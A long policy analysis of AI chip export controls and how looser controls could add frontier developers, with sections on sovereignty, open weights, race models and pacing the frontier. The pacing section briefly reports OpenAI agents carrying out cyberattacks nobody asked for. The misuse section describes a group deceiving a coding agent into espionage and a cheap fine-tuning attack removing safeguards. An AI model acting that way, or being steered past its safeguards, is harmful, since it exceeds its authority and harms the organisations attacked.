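Alibaba and Tencent sell cloud computing, so they could rent H200s to start-ups. But they also develop their own models, and during a shortage they would have good reason to keep the chips. Sales to China would therefore strengthen the largest companies first, even though some start-ups have better models than most large companies.

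### What happened after the January 2026 rule

In November, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published figures on the licences for Nvidia and AMD chips, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). The rest of the table comes from press reports that rely on unnamed sources.

| Stage | Number of chips | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Exporters asked to ship | 3.4 million | December 2025 to May 2026 |
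| The US government approved | 879,000 | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| Beijing might admit | Fewer than 200,000 | July 2026 |
| Chips waiting in Hong Kong | About 600,000 | Early November 2026 |
| Several large companies each had | About 10,000 | Early November 2026 |

The applications suggest that CFR's figure of three million was a realistic estimate of demand, although exporters may have asked for more than they expected to sell. The US government approved about a quarter of the total, almost exactly the number IAPS had estimated the rule would allow. Tencent's share was 150,000, Alibaba's 75,000, Baidu's 43,000 and the carmaker BYD's 4,000. The Pentagon lists all four as having links to the Chinese military.

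Beijing had already started to block the chips. *Export Controls*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that Chinese customs officials told shipping agents in January that H200s were "not permitted" to enter the country. The government also told technology companies to stop ordering them. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), thinks Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia.

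Beijing relaxed this position slightly in July. Officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should use Chinese chips for inference where possible. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) said the aim was to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while China continued to pursue self-sufficiency.

Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress in mid-July that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), and a few other companies expected similar deliveries.

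According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), most of the licensed chips had to stay outside the mainland. Hong Kong was an obvious place to put them because US export controls treat it as part of China, so a licence for China can cover it. If the report of 600,000 chips there is right, they have more peak computing power than the early-2026 training run needed, and most of it was unused.

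Nvidia's sales cast doubt on that number. It sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation products to China in the quarter ending 25 October, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That would buy 64,000 chips at $37,500 each, or 120,000 at $20,000. If Kessler was right in July, almost the whole stockpile must have arrived between then and early November, mostly within that quarter. Nvidia may not have counted all of those chips as sales yet, or the stockpile may be much smaller than Reuters' sources believed.

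Nvidia stopped shipping AI chips to China in November. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, didn't explain why or say whether shipments would resume. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned as chief executive the week before. Nvidia's next quarterly forecast leaves out revenue from data-centre customers in China, according to Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*.

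The deliveries probably didn't change any developer's position. Ten thousand H200s are useful to a company that is short of good chips, but they amount to only 0.15% of OpenAI's projected stock for the end of 2026. The first sizeable deliveries also came after the British and American governments tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, so they can't explain that model's strong results.

The RTX Pro 5500 order could add more compute than all the H200s delivered so far. If each card stays below the 4,800 TPP limit in the chip rules, it is at most 0.3 times as fast as an H100, so 3 million would provide up to about 900,000 H100-equivalents. The cards are a poor substitute for H200s in large training runs, which need fast links between chips, but companies could use them to run models for customers, freeing better chips for research.

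### Selling the newest chips to China

The Trump administration decided in November 2025 not to sell China a version of Nvidia's then-flagship Blackwell chip, such as the rumoured B30A (Khan, Burga and colleagues, 2025, *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?*). Reversing that decision would let Chinese companies buy more compute per chip. The GB300, a Blackwell chip, is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 or H200 in 8-bit arithmetic, so 1.2 million GB300s would match the three million H200s in the CFR scenario.

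Nvidia could probably supply 1.2 million chips. Epoch AI's comparison with Huawei implies that Nvidia will make about 6 million AI chips in 2026, so this would be a fifth of its output. Critics quoted by Technopolis News say as much as 20% of Nvidia's revenue already comes from demand linked to China, including from companies that rent chips in other countries.

By the entry test, this sale would have the same effect as selling three million H200s, since five equal buyers would each get 9% of the leader's stock either way. But a company needs fewer of the newer chips for one large cluster, which simplifies the network, and Nvidia will keep making them in large numbers after it moves its older production lines to other products.

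Chinese companies clearly want Blackwell chips. AsiaOne reports that sellers in the unofficial market were asking more than 20 million yuan for a Blackwell server in October, over three times the price of an H200 server. It is less clear whether Beijing would let companies import them. In the CFR article, Michael Horowitz suggested that China might reject the H200 and hold out for Blackwell chips. But Beijing's main objection is to dependence on American technology, and better American chips would make Chinese ones even harder to sell.

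### Letting Chinese companies rent chips abroad

Chinese companies rented about a million H100-equivalents abroad in 2026, about 15% of OpenAI's projected stock at the end of the year. They are forecast to be renting 2.8 million at the end of 2027, which would be only 10% of OpenAI's stock if OpenAI quadruples its compute again. By the entry test, even unrestricted access to foreign data centres would leave each Chinese developer far behind.

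A company with good methods evidently doesn't need half the leader's chips to get close to the frontier. Moonshot, which reportedly relied on Nvidia chips abroad for Kimi K3, was within three points of the frontier cut-off in the first half of 2026. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, but it doesn't describe the evidence, so the claim needs caution. An export lawyer it quotes thinks the training may have happened outside China.

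Renting also avoids several of the obstacles to buying. The chips never enter China, so Chinese customs can't stop them. The data centre's owner borrows the money for the hardware, so a start-up can pay as it goes. The start-up can also rent Nvidia's newest chips, but long contracts remain a problem.

The November rule could remove much of this compute. The investment bank Jefferies expects it to reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion next year, according to Technopolis News. Google's chips cost Anthropic about $38,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, the lost sales would equal 1.1 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, not far below the 1.8 million that Chinese companies had been expected to add through rentals by the end of 2027.

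BIS could loosen the rule without withdrawing it, by approving more licences or raising the threshold of 12 million TPP. A small increase in the threshold wouldn't help with frontier training, because BIS would have to raise it about 900-fold to let one company rent a tenth of OpenAI's projected stock from a single data centre. Morrison Foerster nevertheless lists the threshold, and the way BIS combines linked data centres, among the main subjects companies should consider commenting on.

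A middle course would allow rentals of H200-class chips only. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes the rule as a way to bring remote access closer to its existing controls on physical shipments. By that logic, a company that may buy an H200 in Shanghai could also rent one in Malaysia. This would help start-ups that can't afford to buy chips, but they would still compete with developers using much newer hardware.

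### Sales to the Gulf and other countries

The licences for G42 and Humain each allow up to about 87,500 H100-equivalents, or 1.3% of OpenAI's projected stock. With that many chips, each company would need about 535 days to complete the early-2026 training run. To reach a tenth of OpenAI's projected stock, each would need nearly eight times as many chips as its licence allows.

These licences name local companies as the buyers, but the largest projects that Gulf companies announced in 2025 had American tenants. G42 agreed to build Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. In Saudi Arabia, Humain and xAI planned a 500-megawatt data centre. A local buyer can also rent its chips to someone else, so the licence doesn't determine who will use them.

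Press reports in May 2025 described a preliminary agreement for the United Arab Emirates to import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, with a fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies. If every chip were as fast as a GB300, G42 would get 250,000 H100-equivalents a year and the American companies a million. On those terms, looser controls would give the existing leaders about four times as much added computing power as the local developer.

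G42 could become a serious competitor if it kept its own chips for research and got several times more of them. It would still need researchers and methods good enough to use them, and xAI's experience shows these can be harder to get than a large cluster. A Gulf government could pay for years of losses, so money would be less of an obstacle than it is for Moonshot.

Looser chip rules would do little for European developers such as Mistral, which can already buy advanced chips without a licence. Ending the new licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil would mainly help local data-centre owners by putting them on equal terms with American ones. None of the developers close to the cut-off in early 2026 has its headquarters in these five countries.

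### Do American companies lose or gain chips?

Some analysts worry that making chips for China would leave fewer for American buyers. Thomas Howell, a trade lawyer writing for CSIS, rejects this for the H200. Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips use a more advanced TSMC process, different packaging and newer memory, so Howell concludes that Nvidia can't simply switch H200 production to Vera Rubin, and can make both if customers want them. The 25% tariff on chips for China also gives Nvidia a reason to favour American customers.

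The argument is convincing for finished production lines but weaker over a longer period, because the same few companies make both generations of memory and could move factory space from one to the other. H200s are also useful to American developers. During a shortage that raised rental prices by about 30%, someone in the United States would probably have used the chips reportedly waiting in Hong Kong.

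CSIS also does not defend selling China the newest chips. Those would come from the same production lines that supply OpenAI, Anthropic and the cloud companies, so during a shortage each chip sold to China would leave one fewer for everyone else.

Even so, diversion would barely change the entry test. Epoch AI expected the world's AI compute to roughly triple in 2026, which implies about 40 million new H100-equivalents, so diverting three million would take 7.5% of them. If OpenAI's growth fell by the same proportion, OpenAI would end the year with 6.4 million instead of 6.8 million. Each of five buyers splitting the three million equally would then have 9.4% as much compute as OpenAI, instead of 8.8%.

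Stricter controls have the opposite effect, because the leading American developers can buy the chips that Chinese companies no longer get. Kress said demand for newer chips such as Vera Rubin would keep the November rule from hurting Nvidia's overall revenue. If so, most of the compute that Chinese companies lose will go to other customers, and OpenAI and Anthropic have more money to spend on it than any other independent developer.

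American incumbents would gain most from looser controls on chip sales to the Gulf, because they are major tenants of data centers there. They would probably lose a little from looser controls on sales or rentals to Chinese companies, which would add bidders for the same chips. If the government removed all the controls at once, the richest buyers would still get the most chips.

### The Brookings case for looser controls

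Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (February 2026) argued that the case for strict controls depends on how soon AI will far surpass humans. If a few more years of scaling would produce such a system, delaying China could give the United States a lasting advantage. In Brookings' view, however, progress had plateaued, and leading models were becoming hard to tell apart. In that case, strict controls would mainly shut American companies out of the world's largest chip market and leave it to Chinese competitors.

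Recent scores contradict the claim about a plateau. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 19 points in eleven months, from 154.7 at the end of 2025 to 174 in November 2026. The average since late 2024 has been about 14 points a year.

Some of Brookings' other points don't depend on a plateau. American suppliers lose sales, and Chinese developers have built strong models despite the controls. Brookings cites Z.ai's GLM-5, which it says relied entirely on Chinese chips. But because of the rentals, most of the strong Chinese models are weak evidence that stricter controls would fail.

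The disagreement also matters for how many companies looser controls would add to the frontier. If progress stopped, followers would soon catch up even without many more chips, and looser controls would only speed this up. If progress continues through ever larger training programmes, access to chips can decide whether a follower stays close. Looser controls would therefore have the most effect on who can train frontier models if progress continues this way, which is also when Brookings considers strict controls easiest to justify.

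### Which companies could each change add?

| Change | Compute it could provide | Plausible new frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| H200s to China, within Beijing's reported limit | Fewer than 200,000 H100-equivalents | None |
| H200s to China, with no limit from Beijing | Up to 3 million in the CFR scenario | Alibaba, perhaps ByteDance or Tencent |
| Newest chips to China | About 3 million for a fifth of Nvidia's 2026 output | Alibaba, perhaps ByteDance or Tencent |
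| Rentals abroad | About 1 million in 2026, 2.8 million forecast for 2027 | Moonshot and Alibaba, perhaps Z.ai |
| Gulf sales under current licences | About 87,500 each for G42 and Humain | None |
| Fewer licence requirements elsewhere | Depends on local data centres | None soon |

Alibaba is the company most likely to join the frontier if chip sales are allowed, because it has the money and its model narrowly missed the cut-off in early 2026. ByteDance and Tencent could also pay for the chips, but there is less evidence that their models would then reach the frontier. DeepSeek would benefit if Beijing gave it part of a small allowance of chips, although it was further from the cut-off than Alibaba and has far less money than the three large companies.

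Rentals are the most promising route for start-ups. Moonshot was already close to the leaders while it could rent abroad, and its latest model was about three months behind them in early December. By that measure it is already within six months of them, so looser rental rules would mainly help it stay there. Z.ai, which is on the Entity List, would depend even more on rentals, and BIS might refuse to approve those too.

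Each of these changes would have to last several years. In less than twelve months, H200 exports to China went from a ban to licences, then a Chinese import block, small deliveries and a halt by Nvidia. A company can't plan a series of training runs around a supply that uncertain, even if it can afford the chips.

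## What would it mean if more developers could train frontier models?

If two or three more companies reached the frontier, customers and governments would have more suppliers, and the current leaders would have less control over the technology. The leaders might also feel more pressure to rush their safety work, and more companies could release something dangerous. A country can get many of the benefits without its own frontier developer by running an open-weight model or buying access to a closed one, which costs far less than training a new model.

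### Training a model, running one and buying access

| Kind of access | Main benefit | Main risk | Who can take it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | Control over abilities, safeguards and release | Racing, and one more company that can make a dangerous decision | Governments that control the supply of chips |
| Running an open-weight model | Private use, adaptation and a copy that keeps working | Anyone can remove the safeguards | Nobody, for the version already downloaded |
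| Buying use of a closed model | The strongest models, with no need to own chips | Sudden loss of access, and data sent to another company | The developer or its government |

A company that trains its own model decides what the model learns, which requests it should refuse and when to release it. But foreign governments can still restrict the chips the company needs to train its next model.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can keep sensitive data in-house, adapt the model to a local language and go on using it whatever happens to the developer. But they can also remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall the weights.

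Customers of a closed model depend on its developer for continued access. The developer can watch for misuse and close accounts, which protects everyone else, but it can just as easily cut off honest customers.

### Power, prices and the risk of losing access

According to figures that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI. The fifty top-ranked general-purpose models all come from those two countries, so everyone else depends on a few companies and two governments for this technology.

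The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman describe how a country at the centre of a global network, such as the one banks use to send payment messages, can cut others off from it. Woodward and Rogoyski think frontier AI now gives the countries that produce it the same kind of power. Rasser (2026) points out in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the US government's June 2026 order made two of the most capable American models unavailable worldwide for 18 days. Some businesses had to stop in the middle of tasks. Customers who used the models through the big cloud platforms lost them too, so having several cloud providers didn't protect them. France's president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

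An extra developer would help these customers most if it were outside the United States. OpenAI's and Google's models were still available in June, but a broader order could have covered those as well. Looser chip controls would most likely add Chinese companies, and Beijing could restrict their models too. Having one American and one Chinese supplier is still safer than having only one, but Washington may not let customers use both. The United Arab Emirates had to limit its technology cooperation with China in return for its AI partnership with the United States.

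Competition should also lower prices. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites Stanford figures showing that the cost of GPT-3.5-level performance fell more than 280-fold in the two years to October 2024. Better chips and methods explain part of that fall, so the figures don't isolate the effect of competition. DeepSeek's low-priced R1 is a clearer example, but DeepSeek was a follower, which suggests that customers can get much of this benefit without another company at the frontier. Another frontier developer would mainly lower the price of the newest capabilities.

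Lower prices would also leave each developer with less money for its next training run. If seven companies shared the sales that now support four, some might not stay at the frontier for long.

### What smaller countries can afford

Woodward and Rogoyski estimate what a country with little AI capability of its own could build. The last two rows of the table show their figures for much larger projects.

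| Investment | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Adapting an open-weight model to a national language | Under $10 million per model |
| Testing models and training staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year |
| Running models for government and critical services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| A cluster of 100,000 AI chips | $3–5 billion |
| The United Arab Emirates' AI investments since early 2024 | $148 billion |

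The cost estimate for the cluster may be low. Woodward and Rogoyski say the cluster would need 130–180 megawatts. At the roughly $45 billion per gigawatt in Anthropic's financing deals, it would cost about $6–8 billion.

Running a model costs far less than training one because a single copy needs few chips. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each and would just fit in the memory of 20 H200s. Those chips would cost $750,000 at the earlier price of $37,500 each. A working copy also needs electricity, other equipment and memory for users' conversations, but a government could probably run dozens of copies for less than $100 million.

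Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no country outside the United States and China is credibly on course to train frontier models independently. Even the Emirates' programme relies on American chips. They cite a CNAS index in which about 70% of national AI projects had at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners were American. CNAS concluded that a national data centre mostly moves a country's dependence from American cloud services to another part of the American supply chain. That is still an improvement, because a government can shut off an online service in days, while chips already delivered normally keep working.

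A somewhat older model is good enough for many purposes, such as helping security teams sort through logs, review code and decide which software to patch first. But attackers may have newer tools, because even the best open-weight models lag behind the leading models on cybersecurity. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries keep their own copies of open-weight models, and the hardware to run them, in case the download sites become unavailable.

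### Would restricting open-weight models make people safer?

Gomes argues that restricting open-weight models may backfire. Only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those countries offer AI chips. Most other countries can't train a large model. Without open weights, people there would have to buy from foreign companies or get models through unofficial channels. Activity would then move from places where auditors can see some of it to ones where they can see very little.

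Gomes also questions whether closed models are as safe as they seem. Qi and colleagues found that ten harmful training examples were enough to weaken a model's safeguards. The attack worked on Meta's open-weight Llama 2 and on OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, where it cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

The evidence that a ban on open weights would drive people to riskier alternatives is indirect. Gomes cites chip smuggling and a Gartner survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools, but neither involves such a ban. The fine-tuning experiment is also weaker evidence against closed models than it looks, because OpenAI can inspect the training examples or close the account, which nobody can do once a user has downloaded a model.

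Gomes would allow open-weight models but build checks into chips that could record large training jobs and limit unapproved ones. Existing chips would remain in use for years, though, and people can already run smaller models on ordinary computers. A ban therefore makes the least sense for a model with close open-weight equivalents, since attackers would lose little and honest users could lose a lot. A ban is much easier to justify for a model with a dangerous new ability that no public model has.

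Companies on both sides of this debate have commercial interests in it. In July 2026, after reports that Washington might restrict Chinese open-weight models, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite that week. Nvidia benefits from open-weight models because people need chips to run them, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell services that compete with those models.

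### Misuse and military use

An attacker needs only one capable model whose safeguards don't block the attack. A new developer therefore adds little danger if its model is closed and well safeguarded, but could add a lot if it publishes the weights. Moonshot and Alibaba, two of the most likely newcomers, both publish strong open-weight models. In the British and American government tests in July, the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 didn't prevent it from attempting cyberattacks.

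Closed models don't prevent misuse either. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group, which it attributed to the Chinese state, using its coding agent to spy on about thirty organisations. The group presented the operation to the AI as defensive security testing, and the AI then did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. A few of the intrusions succeeded, but the group had to check the results by hand because the AI invented some of them. Anthropic could at least see what was happening, which it couldn't have done if the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers.

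A rival government would gain more from hosting a frontier developer than from using foreign models. It could see new models before their release, order versions without safeguards and keep access to the models during a war. This is one of the strongest arguments for keeping the chip controls. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, relies on it when he argues that authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI.

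But China's armed forces can already use Chinese models that are only a few months behind the leaders. The benefit of catching up completely would depend on the task. A short lead could be valuable for finding software flaws before the other side fixes them, but would matter much less for translating documents. More chips would also let the armed forces run more copies of a model, even if no Chinese company reached the frontier.

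### How extra teams change a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of a race to develop the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can improve its chances by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

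Each team values its own safe AI at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe AI at 1 − e, where e measures its enmity towards the other teams. A team doesn't care which team builds safe AI when e = 0, and thinks a rival's safe AI would be as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to the team, so the expected gain is ε × s × e ÷ μ. But the team had a 1 ÷ n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε, for an expected loss of ε ÷ n. Teams have no reason to change their safety level when the gain equals the loss:

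s = μ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

With μ = 1 and e = 0.5, four teams would each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of a disaster would be 50%. With seven teams, the safety level would fall to 0.29 and the chance of a disaster would rise to 71%. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by taking risks.

The parameter μ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. At μ = 1, dropping every precaution is worth as much as the whole difference between the weakest and strongest possible teams, while at μ = 8 it is worth an eighth of that difference. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with e = 0.5.

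| Whose capability each team knows | μ = 1, four teams | μ = 1, seven teams | μ = 8, four teams | μ = 8, seven teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 50% | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 68% | 78% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Everyone's | 61% | 75% | 12% | 19% |

Extra teams usually increase the risk, but they lower it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when more teams are racing. The reduction hardly matters in this example because the risk is already tiny.

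The version in which every team knows the others' capabilities is probably closest to the current situation, because companies can test each other's public models. In that version, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e. With e = 0.5, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.4. If a newcomer takes second place and halves the lead, the safety level falls to 0.2. A newcomer in third place doesn't affect the safety level, so looser chip controls might have little effect on the race if they only added companies behind the current leaders.

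That conclusion depends on every team having the same enmity. If the third team is 0.3 behind but has e = 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3 instead of 0.4 by the same reasoning. A Chinese company in third place could therefore matter more than an American one if the Chinese government were especially determined to stop an American company from winning.

In the model, a small group can also race hard. When nobody knows anyone's capability, the risk depends on e × n, so two teams with e = 1 are as dangerous as four with e = 0.5. Karpf (2026) thinks in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the current race among a handful of companies is already likely to lead to the worst outcomes.

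The percentages aren't forecasts. The model has one race, one winner and a single chance of disaster, while real companies release new AI systems every few months and can fix some of their mistakes. Customers may also prefer a safer product, so good safety work doesn't always put a company at a disadvantage.

### When one bad decision is enough

Some decisions are dangerous even if only one developer makes them. Suppose each of n developers has a probability p of publishing the weights of a very dangerous model in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is:

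1 − (1 − p)^n

| Chance for each developer | Four developers | Seven developers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 7% |
| 5% | 19% | 30% |
| 20% | 59% | 79% |

Nick Bostrom and two other philosophers called a version of this problem the unilateralist's curse. Even if every developer honestly tries to judge whether a release is safe, the one that most underestimates the danger goes ahead. The group therefore releases models more often than its typical member thinks wise.

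The formula assumes that each developer decides independently and has the same p. If all of them relied on the same faulty safety test, they might all publish or all hold back. In that case, with p = 5%, the chance that at least one publishes would stay at 5% however many developers there were. If they all made the same decision half the time and decided independently the other half, the chance would be 12% for four developers and 18% for seven. Competition could instead increase the chance by raising p, because a company that expects a rival to publish soon has less reason to wait.

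Good regulation could offset the risk from extra developers by lowering each one's chance of making a harmful mistake. Seven developers with a 2.9% chance each are about as safe as four with a 5% chance each. Extra developers also add less risk when mistakes can be reversed. A company can withdraw a closed model within hours, but it can't take back published weights.

### Slowing down together

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), it asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary.

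In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies should start to slow the rate at which they improve their models. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and that a group of OpenAI agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

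His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety work.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of development.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. The number of developers matters much more for the other two. All four companies in the early-2026 frontier group were American, so an agreement at the second step could have covered the whole group. If Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot had also been in the group, the agreement would have left out three of the seven companies, and the American companies would have had good reason not to slow down without a deal with China.

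Such a deal would be hard to reach while China is behind. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue that China won't accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should use the threat of "throttling" to encourage a deal. If chip controls are part of that threat, loosening them for nothing in return would weaken the American position. Amodei also wants to keep the controls while seeking cooperation with China on safety.

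Even an agreement among American companies could break the law. The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's proposals on the day he published them. Less than a week later, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The subscribers, who want to represent other paying subscribers across the country, argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that customers will get less for their money as a result.

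The subscribers don't object to a company slowing down on its own or asking Congress for new rules. They have to prove that the companies made an agreement, and public support for the same idea from several chief executives is weak evidence of one. They also cite the July statement as a sign that the coordination began earlier.

Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for some safety discussions. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman said companies didn't need to wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would support an exemption for such powerful companies. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse and proposed a different structure for safety talks.

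A law that applied to every developer would avoid the problem, because each company could slow down without making a deal with its competitors. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed such a law in November. The law would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI could improve itself. But a US law would not bind developers in China.

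### Is a small group easier to regulate?

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) argues that the enormous cost of frontier training helps regulators because they can concentrate on five to ten very large companies. The chip supply chain is narrower still, with only one to three companies at many stages, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each type of equipment controlled under international nuclear export rules.

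Adding three Chinese companies to the four American ones would still leave a group small enough for Belfield's approach. The harder problem is that no single government would have authority over all seven.

A small group of rich companies may also gain too much influence over its regulator, a problem known as regulatory capture. In June 2026, Amodei said the government should have the power to block dangerous models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* made a similar accusation and compared such rules to an approval process so expensive that generic drugmakers could never enter the market.

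Amodei replied to similar criticism in August. Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that put frontier companies at a disadvantage, and that the effect of regulation depends on what it requires.

The critics' concern is reasonable for some rules. A $10 million annual audit would cost Moonshot about 1% of its AI revenue but Anthropic less than 0.02%. A ban on publishing the weights of powerful models would hurt open-weight developers without affecting Anthropic's business. But California's law exempts smaller companies from its heavier duties, and limits on the pace of development would mainly hold back the leaders. So governments can regulate frontier AI without keeping small competitors out, but a rule designed by the leaders deserves extra scrutiny.

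### Other ways to widen access

Governments can help more countries and companies use or develop advanced AI without selling more chips to China. The table compares four approaches.

| Approach | Known scale or cost | What participants gain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public compute | Tens of millions to several billion dollars | Cheap chips for research and public services | Usually too small for a frontier run |
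| Pooled regional projects | EU target of €200 billion, with four or five sites of about 100,000 chips | Larger clusters than most members could afford alone | Many users share the chips |
| Guaranteed access for allies | No published cost | Use of the strongest closed models | The supplier can break its promise |
| Allied public-private partnership | 5 gigawatts and hundreds of billions of dollars | A share in frontier training | Needs the leading companies to join |

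Public compute means chips that a government pays for and lets universities, start-ups or public bodies use. At the price given earlier, $2.60 an hour per chip, $100 million would rent about 4,400 H100s for a year. At 25% utilisation, they could perform about 3.4 × 10^25 operations, more than three times the estimated compute used in the final training run of DeepSeek's V4 Pro. That is a lot for a university or start-up, but only about 3% of the compute used in the large early-2026 run in the earlier example.

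The European Union's InvestAI programme is much larger. If each of five sites had 100,000 chips as fast as Nvidia's GB300, they would together have about 1.25 million H100-equivalents, 18% of OpenAI's projected stock for the end of 2026. A single developer using all of one site could complete the early-2026 example run in about 187 days. But by the time the sites open, the leaders will be using far more compute for training. Europe also has to import the chips, and industrial electricity there costs roughly twice as much as in the United States.

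The same money would give Europe a better chance of having a frontier company if the EU reserved most of the chips for one or two developers. But that would leave fewer chips for everyone else and require officials to choose which developers get them. If the main aim is to support research and public services, it makes more sense to share the chips widely.

Guaranteed access would be much cheaper, since allies would use models that American companies have already trained, but allies would have to trust the guarantee. The United States stopped deliberately making the civilian signal of its GPS satellite navigation system less accurate in 2000, but it kept the ability to deny other countries the signal. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems, even though Europe was an American ally. Woodward and Rogoyski think promises about AI are even harder to trust,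 because private companies own the models and have obligations to shareholders and creditors.

A guarantee would be more convincing if the ally could keep a copy of the model in its own data centre. But this would give thieves another place to steal the weights from, and the ally would still need the developer for newer versions.

Belfield's proposed partnership would go furthest. The United States and its allies would train frontier models together with private companies, starting with a pilot project and expanding if it worked. Belfield estimated in 2024 that a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations would be possible by 2030, with tens of millions of H100-equivalents and hundreds of billions of dollars in cumulative investment. Anthropic alone has since signed about $900 billion in commitments, although hundreds of billions seemed an extraordinary sum for any company in 2024.

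The partnership would give allied governments a say over frontier AI without creating many new developers. Belfield's plan would eventually bring the remaining projects into the partnership, which would also reduce the number of teams in the race. Armstrong and colleagues considered mergers the most helpful way to reduce that number. But one very powerful project would concentrate control further, so its members would need real authority over how it used its models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also have little reason to give up their independence while they are winning.
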